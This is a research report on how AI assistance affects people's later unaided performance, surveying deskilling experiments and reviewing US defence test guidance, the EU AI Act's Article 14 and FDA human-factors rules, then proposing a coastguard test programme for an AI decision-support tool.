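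Evidence from aviation suggests that the usual kind of practice may not be enough. Seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the three failures no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues think the training may cover only a few familiar failures. If so, an officer who rehearses the same outage every month may get better at handling it without being any readier for a different one, so the coastguard should vary the exercises and then test her on a fault she has not practised.

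## Experiments on which forms of AI help harm later unaided performance

Experiments can include the comparison group that the studies of doctors and pilots lacked. In the usual design, researchers randomly assign some people to one form of AI help and others to none, take the help away, and give everyone the same unaided test. The difference between the groups' scores is the skilling effect. If a third group gets a different form of help, such as hints instead of answers, researchers can also learn which form does more harm.

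These experiments are short, and most participants are learning or practising something simple. A negative skilling effect therefore usually means that people learned less or tried less hard than they would have without AI, not that they lost a skill they had used for years.

### When the answers stop

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu and colleagues report three experiments with 1,222 online participants in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen 191 could use a chatbot built on GPT-5 during the first 12. The researchers had given the chatbot each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The chatbot disappeared without warning for the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong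 answer reduced their pay, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

| Unaided test | People analysed | Solved: had AI / never had AI | Skipped: had AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw in how it excluded participants. To screen out people who could not do fractions, the researchers removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 41 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. Weaker participants therefore tended to be removed from the group without AI but kept in the group with it, which would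 have made the AI look more harmful than it was.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave 667 people three easy problems before the chatbot appeared, and used only those to decide whom to exclude. This removed about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave the people without AI a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, and removed it when the chatbot disappeared, so that both groups faced the same change of screen. The gap in problems solved fell from 16 percentage points to 6, which is the more believable estimate for fractions. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

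The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Participants answered five questions with or without the chatbot and then three without it. The researchers again gave both groups a pretest and a sidebar, so the flaw in the first experiment does not explain the 13-point gap. But this was the smallest of the three experiments, and the pretest was a single question.

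In all three experiments, the extra skips were only about half of the extra unsolved problems. Skipping therefore can't account for the whole gap, even if participants would have solved everything they skipped. The rest could come from missed learning or from careless answers by people who no longer felt like trying. The researchers suspect that unaided work feels slow to people who have got used to instant answers. A bonus for accuracy would have helped to separate lost skill from reduced effort, but they did not offer one.

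### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers learning to use Trio, a library of Python code for running several operations at once, as they might need to at work. More than half had at least seven years' experience, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the full solution. All then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

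The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the available marks, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. They were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. The AI did help people finish. All 26 programmers who had it completed the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

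The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and had to fix them themselves. Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did this work, suggests this extra practice may explain why the group without AI did better. This is plausible, and it matters for decision support because an operator's main contribution is often to catch the AI's errors. But the researchers had not planned to compare results by question type.

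In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the participants on the first recruitment platform who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another platform, where they could check screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside help, and any cheating could have made the gaps in their results larger or smaller. Officers could also use AI during an unaided test if a coastguard let them take it at home.

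### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

In both studies, access to the AI was randomly assigned, but participants decided how to use it. At the end of their second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people what they had mainly used the chatbot for.

| Reported use of the chatbot | People | Solved later, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% |
| To get hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% |
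| Did not use it | 37 | 89% |
| Never had it | 277 | 77% |

Differences in ability or motivation may explain some or all of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints, so these figures don't establish that answers do the harm or that hints are safe. The people who ignored the chatbot solved 12 percentage points more problems than those who never had it, even though both groups practised in the same way. They were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. The pretest showed no significant difference between the groups, but it had only three easy problems and would not reveal much.

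Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the programmers who had AI into six patterns of use.

| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
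| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking the AI to check or repair the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The best and fourth-best patterns began in almost the same way, with the AI writing the code, but the two programmers in the first row then asked questions about it. Asking a few questions afterwards might undo the harm of receiving a full answer, but two people are far too few to show it. The slowest programmers also learned the least, so spending a long time with an AI doesn't guarantee learning. Whether people pasted the AI's code or typed it out by hand didn't seem to matter either.

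The logic-puzzle study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, measured when people asked for help as well as how often. Participants who spent a larger share of their time working alone before the first request improved more. One extra minute alone, out of a 20-minute phase, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later. The number of requests was not associated with improvement. These results fit the idea that people should attempt a problem before they see the AI's answer. But the people who waited longest may have been the most determined, and determined people tend to improve anyway.

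### Assigning hints, feedback and prices

Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested whether hints are safer than answers in a field experiment that assigned high-school students different forms of AI help while they practised mathematics. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Students with unrestricted ChatGPT did better in practice than students without AI, but worse in a later unaided exam. A tutor with guardrails that encouraged hints in place of full solutions prevented this loss, but did not raise exam scores above those of students who had never had AI. The students with unrestricted ChatGPT did not realise that their performance had suffered, so asking them would have missed the effect.

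This is better evidence for hints than the patterns of use, because the students did not choose which version they got. But Maier and colleagues cite earlier findings that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners, and that people may find ways around it. A coastguard also could not replace a distress alert with a hint while a yacht was sinking. Hints are better suited to training simulators and to routine cases where a delay is harmless.

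Maier and colleagues tested whether people could keep access to full answers without becoming dependent on them. They gave 704 people in the UK ten fraction problems, followed by six more without help. Their assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the answer only if the participant explicitly asked for it. After each problem, some participants also received short written metacognitive feedback, which is feedback about the learner's own thinking. It described how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice, and what to notice about their understanding next time. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer with no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

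| Condition | Correct in practice | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Correct later, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 68% | – | 65% |
| AI only | 77% | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 79% | 13% | 67% |
| AI with fewer points for more help | 74% | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 78% | 10% | 64% |

With the conditions combined, people who had AI with feedback scored about 66% on the unaided test, compared with about 60% for those who had AI without feedback. The improvement was narrowly statistically significant on the researchers' planned one-sided test, but would not have been on a stricter two-sided test. People who had feedback also scored only about as well as those who had practised without AI. Feedback changed behaviour mainly by making people less likely to ask for several full answers in a row. After asking for one full answer, people asked for the next one too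 in 56% of cases with feedback, compared with 70% without.

The points system did not significantly reduce requests for full answers or improve later scores. It made people use the assistant less overall, which suggests they avoided useful guidance as well as answers. A coastguard that penalised trainees for consulting the tool might get the same result.

The AI alone did not significantly lower later scores in this experiment, but the result is compatible with the 6-point loss that Liu and colleagues found. Scores were 3 points lower with the AI alone, and they varied enough that the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 5. Differences between the two designs could also have affected the results. Only 39% of people with the AI alone ever asked for a full answer, whereas 61% of the chatbot group in Liu and colleagues' second experiment used it mainly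 for answers. Maier and colleagues had also told participants beforehand that they would take a test without AI. A coastguard could easily give such a warning, although no experiment here randomised whether participants received one.

The logic-puzzle experiment instead varied how many points participants gave up for help. Its 124 participants used a set of clues to put six objects in order. In two of the three groups, they could learn the position of one object at a time from a simulated AI that was always right. They gave up 0.1 points each time in one group and 0.18 in the other.

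| Condition | Average requests | Improvement in correct placements per minute |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.95 |
| Expensive help | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Cheap help | 6.67 | 1.32 |

The order is what one would expect if easy access to help reduces learning, but the evidence is weak. The differences in requests and in improvement met only a lenient statistical threshold, at which one test in ten would show an effect when there was none. The difference in speed was clearer. After the help was removed, people who had had easy access to it took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had AI, and were no less accurate. A coastguard should therefore measure speed as well as accuracy when it tests operators without AI.

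### Coaching and answering in news verification

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people at three sessions over four weeks. At each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed the items with a chatbot, judged them again, and then judged new items alone. The discussions raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, but accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower at the last session than at the first.

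Rani and colleagues gave all 67 participants the same chatbot, which they had instructed to persuade people of the right answer. They then used a language model to sort the conversations by the chatbot's strategies, and looked for correlations between those strategies and accuracy on fake items. The experiment therefore did not compare using AI "as a coach" with using it as a crutch, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the lesson as a choice between the two.

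Guiding questions were correlated with better detection later without the chatbot (0.29) and with worse detection during the discussion (−0.18, which could be chance). This is the pattern one would hope to see from coaching. But asking people how confident they were, which also sounds like coaching, was correlated with worse detection later (−0.42). With 21 strategies and several measures of accuracy, a few correlations would probably look significant by chance. These results justify an experiment that assigns some people to a chatbot that asks questions and others to one that gives answers.

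The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret because everyone used the chatbot, and people without it might also have declined if they had grown bored with the task. When participants judged items at the start of each session, before using the chatbot, the fall was only 6.8 points and could have been due to chance. A lost skill should have shown up there as well. Tiredness or a temporary dependence on the chatbot would fit the results better, as the researchers partly acknowledge. In an earlier single-session study by the same group, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% with a chatbot and returned to 60% on new items without it, so people's unaided performance had neither improved nor worsened.

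### The configurations compared

The table brings these results together. "Empty" means that none of these experiments provides a usable comparison.

| Configuration | Performance with the AI | Later unaided performance | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer given at once | Better in fractions, reading and school mathematics; no significant time saved in programming | Worse than with no AI in all four | Moderate: experiments on several tasks, but with learners and mostly in short sessions |
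| Answer after an attempt | Better for doctors diagnosing written cases and for people checking news | Empty: the news study had no group without AI | None on skill |
| Hints | Better in fractions, where people could still ask for the answer | About the same as with no AI in fractions and school mathematics | Limited: two experiments, both with learners |
| Help on request, at a price | Empty | Less improvement than with no AI when help was cheap | Weak: one small experiment with borderline results |
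| Regular work without AI | Empty | Empty | None from experiments; the colonoscopy studies conflict |

The first row needs a qualification because participants in these experiments got an answer only if they asked for one, and some never asked. The coastguard's tool shows its flag whether or not the officer wants it. This could do more harm because she can't choose to work the case out first, but none of these experiments tested answers that appear automatically.

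Requiring an answer before the flag appears and switching the tool off for part of each watch are two of the options in the table with the least evidence. A coastguard might most want to use these two, because they would preserve some practice without withholding the tool's output altogether. Both are plausible, and the time-alone result from the logic puzzles gives the first some indirect support. But the news participants gave their own answer before every discussion and did not become better at judging news alone. An attempt may teach people little if they make it carelessly because they know the answer is coming.

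### From learners to trained operators

The results apply most directly to people who are still learning. Shen and Tamkin's programmers are the closest to trained operators, which is why *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) places their experiment between studies of learners and studies of skilled workers. Programmers with AI scored lower on average at every level of experience, including seven years or more. But Trio was new to all of them, so they had no skill in it to lose. The findings therefore apply better to a recruit, or to an officer new to a coast, than to an officer who has read tracks in the same waters for 20 years.

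The short exposure also limits the conclusions. As with the Polish doctors, it is more likely to reduce effort than to erase a long-practised skill, but reduced effort might affect an expert as quickly as a novice. Over months, the effect could grow as people miss more practice, or shrink as they learn when to work alone. Most of these researchers tested people within minutes of removing the help, so they could not tell how long the effect lasted. But the researchers in the news study tested people again two weeks later, before they used the chatbot, and found a smaller decline that could have been due to chance.

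The AI in these experiments was also unusually reliable. Liu and colleagues supplied their chatbot with the solutions, the puzzle AI never made a mistake, and Rani and colleagues removed the six news items that their system had misjudged, so participants lost little by copying. An officer whose tool is wrong one time in ten has more reason to keep judging tracks herself, provided she finds out about its errors. If so, a more accurate tool could cause more skill loss, and a coastguard might need to retest unaided performance after an update that improved the tool.

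Some features of the experiments probably exaggerate the harm AI would do to watch officers' skills. Participants solving fractions or puzzles could see the right answer after a mistake, so those without AI learned quickly. Watch officers often never discover what happened to a vessel, so they would improve slowly even without the tool and would miss less learning by using it. Officers also have stronger reasons to try than people who receive the same fee however they perform. They could still lose some skill, and even a small loss matters more when lives depend on it.

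A chatbot's user can choose between an answer, a hint and an explanation, but an officer who sees a flag on a radar display can't. Advice to "ask for explanations" is of little use when the tool can't give them, so the coastguard would have to build the choice into the interface. In a simulator, it could randomly assign recruits to see the flag at once, to see it after recording their own judgement, or to see only the relevant evidence, such as a vessel's speed and its distance from a reef. A fourth group would train without the tool. If all four groups took the same unaided test a week later, the coastguard would learn whether recording a judgement first or seeing only the evidence protects the skill its officers need.

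## What official test guidance and law require

The main US defence guidance, the EU's AI Act and the US rules on medical devices do not describe a trial like that one, in which recruits train with different versions of a tool and then work without it. They deal more with whether operators can understand an AI's output and act on it, but much of this is advice, and the binding parts rarely set a score that operators must reach.

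### The Pentagon's 13 concepts

Human-systems integration is the work of fitting a system to the people who use it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, listed it among the shortcomings in AI testing. In April 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) produced a framework for testing it. CDAO (2024) announced the framework that May, with three others on testing AI models, systems integration and operational use.

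The framework is guidance, so a programme can depart from it without breaking any rule. It covers 13 concepts, grouped by the stages of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), US Air Force officer John Boyd's model of decision-making. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarises what testers should do about each concept. The table lists those tasks as questions.

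| Stage | Concept | What testers should find out |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Mental models | Can operators predict what the system will do? |
| | Boundary awareness | Do they know its limitations? |
| | Situation awareness | Do they know what is happening, by measures other than their own ratings? |
| | Information quality: objectivity | Is the information accurate and certain enough for their needs? |
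| | Information quality: utility | Does it help them complete their tasks? |
| | Information quality: interpretability | Can they understand it when their workload spikes? |
| | Explainable AI | Do explanations change decisions and mission performance? |
| Decide | Trust and reliance | Does trust match the system's performance in different conditions? |
| | Emergence | Does unscripted play produce behaviour nobody expected? |
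| | Workload | How heavy is it in normal and abnormal conditions? |
| Act | Function allocation | Which tasks fall to people and which to the machine? |
| | Usability | Are the parts, and the whole, easy to use and fit for the task? |
| | Training quality | Does the training work for typical operators? |

CDAO wants testers to combine behavioural tests, surveys and interviews. If a coastguard used this approach to test officers' trust in a tool, the survey would record what officers believe about it, their overrides would show how far they rely on it, and interviews might explain any difference between the two. CDAO also admits that several concepts still need new survey scales and that there is no ready-made measure for explanations or emergence.

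The guidance advises testers not to promise in a test plan to measure situation awareness unless they will get the resources to do it. It also advises them to assess training on representative service members rather than engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews. The later Patriot test had the opposite problem because its crews were poorly trained. In both cases, the results would be weak evidence of how an ordinary crew performs.

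The framework counts trust as calibrated when operators' reliance on the system matches its performance. An officer who accepted a random nine in ten outputs from a tool that is right nine times in ten would meet this definition, although she would do better to accept them all, as in the earlier example of random overrides. Testers therefore need to check which outputs operators accept as well as how many. None of the framework's 13 concepts covers deliberation as such, so a programme could address all of them without finding out whether operators weigh an output before acting on it.

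### A warning about skill without a test for it

The framework mentions skill loss briefly, under training quality, where it warns that operators stop practising the tasks an AI takes over. It includes no dedicated measure of skill loss and no trial design for detecting it.

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook adds that service members often become less engaged in their work as an AI takes over tasks. It recommends that test plans consider evaluating both the AI and its operators after the system enters service, and that training continue and adapt as the AI changes. It does not specify whether the AI should be on or off while operators are evaluated. In the six-month example given earlier, only a test without the tool showed that officers had fallen behind colleagues who had never used it.

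The guidebook comes closer to a test of unaided performance in its advice on runtime assurance. In this design, a monitor checks a machine-learning model while it runs and switches to a more dependable alternative when the model's output seems unreliable. The guidebook advises testers to verify that the monitor detects unreliable output, that the switch happens in time, and that the alternative performs adequately. If the alternative is a person, testers should also rule out problems with attention, fatigue, response time and bias.

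Testing whether a human backup performs adequately requires testing her without the AI. But the guidebook's examples of human problems don't include loss of skill, and an operator who passes before the system enters service may no longer pass two years later. Bainbridge's warning about industrial plants also applies here, because the backup takes over in the cases that are hardest for the AI.

### Calibrated trust and teaming in the 2025 guidebooks

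Testers have established ways to measure stress and workload, but the Department of Defense's February guidebook says that measures of human-machine teaming "are still evolving". It suggests looking at three things.

- The team's perspective is what the human and the machine each know about the situation. The coastguard's tool may have the radar track while the officer has the radio call, and neither has the full picture.
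- Cooperative behaviour includes passing a task from one to the other. If an officer and an AI-controlled camera are searching the same stretch of coast, testers should ask who decides which part each covers, and whether that can change during the search.
- Resources include power and processing for the machine and manageable stress for the human. The guidebook also treats attention as a resource that the team should direct to its most important tasks.

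The guidebook also warns that measuring outcomes alone is not enough. Tests can cover only a small part of the conditions an AI will meet, so a good result in one condition may not carry over to others, and testers also need to know whether the decision was made for valid reasons. The guidebook therefore calls for testers to instrument the decision-making algorithms and measure where the team's attention goes. Neither would show whether an officer considered another explanation for a drifting yacht, so a coastguard would still need the changed-evidence test.

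A hypothetical case in the guidebook shows how a contract can undermine an interface before anyone designs it. Developers train a chemical-agent detector and are rewarded for detecting as many attacks as possible. The training penalises missed attacks heavily, so false alarms increase, perhaps until the detector is useless on a real mission. It would be reasonable for operators to learn to ignore such a detector. Testers should find out what the developers are trying to maximise before blaming the operators or the interface.

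The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, published in September 2025, excludes human decision aids that do not physically act, so it is less directly relevant than its title suggests. The coastguard's tool would be outside its scope, but a drone that proposes a search route and flies it once an officer approves would probably be covered.

Its distinction between trust and trustworthiness is still helpful for decision support. Trust varies with a person's experience, training and personality, while trustworthiness is a property of the system that testers can measure more objectively. Testers should list the conditions in which the system works, those in which it fails, and those in which its performance is uncertain. A coastguard could use the same three lists to write its boundary test, and the third would show officers where nobody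 yet knows how far to rely on the tool.

The guidebook also distinguishes systems in which a human approves each recommendation, systems that a human only monitors, and systems that act with no human oversight. The same machine may move between these arrangements; in one example, a driverless vehicle handles clear roads alone but stops at roadworks and calls a remote operator. Testers should examine these handovers, including what happens when the expected human help never comes. The guidebook calls existing models and measures of human-autonomy teaming neither comprehensive nor mature.

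### The manual that binds defence programmes

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) goes further than the guidebooks because Pentagon programmes have to follow it. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and governs operational testing, in which military users try a system under realistic conditions. Its list of things to evaluate includes:

- how far users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for;
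- whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission;
- whether users have confidence in the system and can interpret its decisions;
- whether the instructions and resources they receive are good enough.

The first two would have been relevant to Patriot, whose developers assumed that crews could compensate for misclassified tracks. The manual also requires each programme to include a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming in its overall test plan. Programmes must set criteria for retesting a system after it enters service, which matters because an update can leave operators with an outdated mental model.

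Test agencies must keep a separate set of test data that the developers never see. It must include cases unlike the training data and may include erroneous inputs. The set is meant for testing the AI, but the same cases would suit a test of operator reliance, since they are likely to produce real errors for operators to catch.

However, the manual sets no pass mark for prediction or reaction, so each programme has to choose its own. It calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments" of operators without specifying which. Its list of human-machine measures does not include how well users perform without the AI. It also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it would cover a vessel classifier trained on labelled tracks but not a chatbot that advises a commander.

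### What still applies in late 2026

CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation*, a web page of resources for defence programmes, still listed the human-systems framework in July 2026. The Pentagon was therefore still offering it as advice, but the listing doesn't show how many programmes use it. The two guidebooks never had legal force, and both describe themselves as early guidance that will need updating. The manual also provides for revisions, so programmes should check the Pentagon's directives website for the current version before relying on it.

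In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered cuts to the office behind the manual, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The cuts left it with 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He also ended its contractor support. The order did not change the manual, and the armed services have their own agencies to run operational tests. But for systems on its oversight list, the office reviews test plans and decides whether to allow exceptions to the manual. With half the staff, it probably has less time to check whether a plan tests how operators handle the AI's errors or only promises to consider human-AI teaming.

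### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them with suitable interface tools so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment, credit scoring and dispatching emergency services. A coastguard tool that prompts lifeboat launches could plausibly belong to the last group.

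The people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when it gives information or recommendations for a human decision;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
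- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure.

These duties match much of what the earlier tests measure. An officer who needs a supervisor's code and runs out of time formally has an override, but it is hard to argue that she can use it effectively. The duty on automation bias is easier to meet without improving officers' decisions. A provider could display a warning that people tend to over-rely on AI, and officers might know this and still accept bad outputs.

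Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This rule comes closest to requiring deliberation, but its value depends on how independent the two checks are. Two people who see the same highlighted match may make the same mistake, as the Patriot operators did with the US Navy jet.

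The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore gives no legal force to the ICRC's position on human judgement in attacks, and a navy could use a tool without the oversight that Article 14 would require if a civilian coastguard used it.

Article 14 also does not yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

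The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they define in advance, but Article 14 does not specify how many overseers to test or how many errors they should catch. Harmonised standards could fill this gap, since a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, no harmonised standard set out a test for Article 14, and the Commission gave the lack of finished standards as a main reason for the delay. The European standards bodies were still drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight.

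### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed test of the interface itself. Its guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) covers devices that could cause serious harm if people use them wrongly. A manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, where a mistake or omission could seriously harm someone or compromise medical care. It then runs a validation test with these features:

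1. Participants represent the people who will use the device, with at least 15 from each distinct group, such as nurses and patients.
2. They use the final design in realistic conditions and perform every critical task without help.
3. They receive the same training as real users, followed by a gap of an hour to several days so that they can forget some of it.
4. Testers observe what participants do, question them about essential information that observation cannot reveal, and interview them about mistakes and difficulties.
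5. The manufacturer traces each serious error to its cause and decides whether a change to the design could reduce the risk.

The test has no fixed pass rate, because one dangerous error may matter more than many harmless ones. Fifteen participants are usually enough to reveal common problems. If a confusing button causes 10% of users to make a mistake, the chance that at least one of the 15 makes it is about 79%. But fifteen participants are too few to estimate how often people follow a wrong output. The test needs to include wrong outputs only if the manufacturer treats handling them as a critical task. For some software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, the FDA separately recommends a study comparing how accurately clinicians read the images with and without it.

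Some clinical decision software is exempt from these requirements because US law does not count it as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is exempt if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information that clinicians normally use, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she need not rely mainly on them. A program that compares a patient's record with treatment guidelines and shows its reasons to a doctor could qualify. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to some software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

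The exemption's fourth condition requires that doctors be able to deliberate, but nobody has to show that they do. Morey and colleagues studied nursing students who followed misleading predictions even though the evidence was on the screen. The tool in the study might not have qualified for the exemption, but the result suggests that showing people the evidence may not be enough to keep them from relying mainly on a recommendation.

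### What each regime leaves out

| Regime | Understanding | Action | Deliberation | Retained skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO framework (guidance) | Predicting the system, knowing its limits, situation awareness | Reliance, workload, usability | No separate concept | A brief warning, with no measure or trial |
| Department of Defense manual (binding on its programmes) | Predicting and interpreting the system | Reacting to unexpected behaviour | Not among its human-machine measures | Not among its human-machine measures |
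| Article 14 (law, not yet applicable) | Knowing limits and interpreting output | Being able to override and stop | Awareness of automation bias; two-person check for biometric identification | No provision |
| FDA human-factors validation (guidance for device makers) | Questions on essential information | Observed performance of critical tasks | Interviews about mistakes, but no test of weighing evidence | Only a short gap after training |

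All four regimes rely on people to notice when the machine is wrong. The 2024 Blueprint for Action from the REAIM summit on military AI takes the same approach and holds that humans must remain responsible for how armed forces use AI. A panel report by Helmer and colleagues objects that people often assume, without effective testing, that human intervention will correct machine errors. It recommends adapting human-factors methods to systems that need monitoring after deployment. This would allow repeated tests of unaided performance, though the report does not provide such a test.

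A reasonable explanation for the gap in the last column is that a device maker can test whether a nurse understands an alarm, but her hospital controls how many shifts she later works with the alarm on and how often she practises without it. The FDA regulates the device, so responsibility for skill loss that takes months to appear easily falls to employers and professional bodies. The same division exists under Article 14 of the AI Act, although the Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.

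The Pentagon has less reason to leave the question open, because the same department buys the AI, trains the operators and decides when they work without it. Its guidebook already recommends evaluations after fielding, and these could include a periodic test of operators working without the AI.

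## A test programme from prototype to service

A coastguard that wants to know whether its officers deliberate and keep their skills has to add tests of both to whatever the rules require. It can borrow much of the structure from nuclear power. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) sets out how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews control rooms, from the first analysis of tasks to the monitoring of operators in a working plant. The guidance is not about AI, and it describes what plant owners should do without reporting their results.

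A programme for the coastguard tool could have five stages. The numbers of officers and all the thresholds in this section are illustrative.

| Stage | Question | Who takes part | What the result can change | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | Which tracks should the tool help with? | Stored tracks and past decisions | The division of work, or the tool itself | No division beats officers alone |
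| Prototype sessions | Can officers read the display and work the controls? | 8 officers a round, different each time | Wording, layout, controls | A dangerous misreading that survives redesign |
| Simulator trial | Do officers understand the output, act correctly on it and weigh it? | 40 officers in ordinary crews | Interface, training, staffing | Failure on any pass/fail criterion |
| Operational trial | Does the tool help on real watches, and do officers keep their skills? | 180 officers, half with the tool | Procedures, practice without the tool | Serious harm linked to the tool, or too large a loss of skill |
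| Service | Do the earlier results still hold? | Every officer | Training, or a return to an older version | The same limits, after which the coastguard suspends the tool |

The tests that take the least effort come first because mistakes become harder to fix as the programme goes on. Changing a label on a mock-up takes an afternoon, but changing it after 180 officers have learned it means retraining them all.

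### Dividing the work and trying out the screen

At the first stage, testers run the tool on stored tracks and compare it with officers' unaided decisions in different conditions.

| | Tool right | Officers right without it |
|---|---|---|
| Calm water, 800 tracks | 776 | 592 |
| Heavy swell, 200 tracks | 124 | 148 |
| Total | 900 | 740 |

If the tool showed its output only in calm water, and officers accepted it there, they would make 776 + 148 = 924 right decisions, more than the officers or the tool would make alone. Singh and Szajnfarber included a similar split in their simulation of the mined road, dividing the classification work by terrain because the AI was fast but erratic across terrains and the simulated humans were slower but steadier.

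The stored tracks can't show how officers would react to a tool that switches off in bad weather. Suppose five of the eight officers in the first prototype session take its blank screen to mean that no vessel is in danger. The designers add a message that the tool is off because of the swell, and eight other officers try the new version. The NRC recommends checking a correction with the method used to find the problem, and making sure the correction hasn't caused a new one.

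Officers who help at this stage should not take part in the simulator trial, because they have seen the tool's weaknesses and may have suggested some of the fixes. The NRC excludes people who took part in earlier evaluations. It also wants the testers to have had no part in the design, though they may work for the same organisation as the designers.

### Choosing the crews

The tool's engineers would do well in the simulator trial because they know what data it uses, and the coastguard's best crew might catch errors most crews would miss. The NRC therefore wants licensed operators instead of engineers or trainers, and rules out crews chosen for their skill or unusual experience. The sample should vary in qualifications, experience and age, as the workforce does. Crews should also work at minimum, normal and maximum staffing. If one officer sometimes covers a night watch alone, some test watches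 should have only one officer.

New and experienced officers both need to take part, and testers should report the two groups' results separately. *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016) compared people who read mammograms for the UK's breast screening service. On the same difficult test cases, 59 new readers detected 72% of cancers, while 726 more experienced readers detected 86%. Such a gap could also distort a test of skill loss. If 40% of the officers with the tool were new, but only 20% of those without it, a 14-point gap would make the first group score almost 3 points lower, even if the tool had caused no skill loss. Testers can prevent this by randomising new and experienced officers separately.

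Under the NRC's guidance, participants train until their scores stop changing, but they don't rehearse the test scenarios. The test therefore shows how a crew performs once it is used to the tool. The coastguard should also keep the training scores, which show how officers perform while still learning, because some will face an emergency in their first week with the tool.

For a realistic workload, the NRC asks for sudden surges after quiet periods, sudden lulls after busy ones, and tiring work such as night shifts and repetitive tasks. It also warns against filling a trial with familiar "textbook" accidents. A suitable coastguard watch might start at three in the morning with two empty hours, followed by a ferry fire and six flags in ten minutes, one of them false. The people who play skippers on the radio need scripts, because someone who knows that a flag is false might sound reassuring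 without meaning to.

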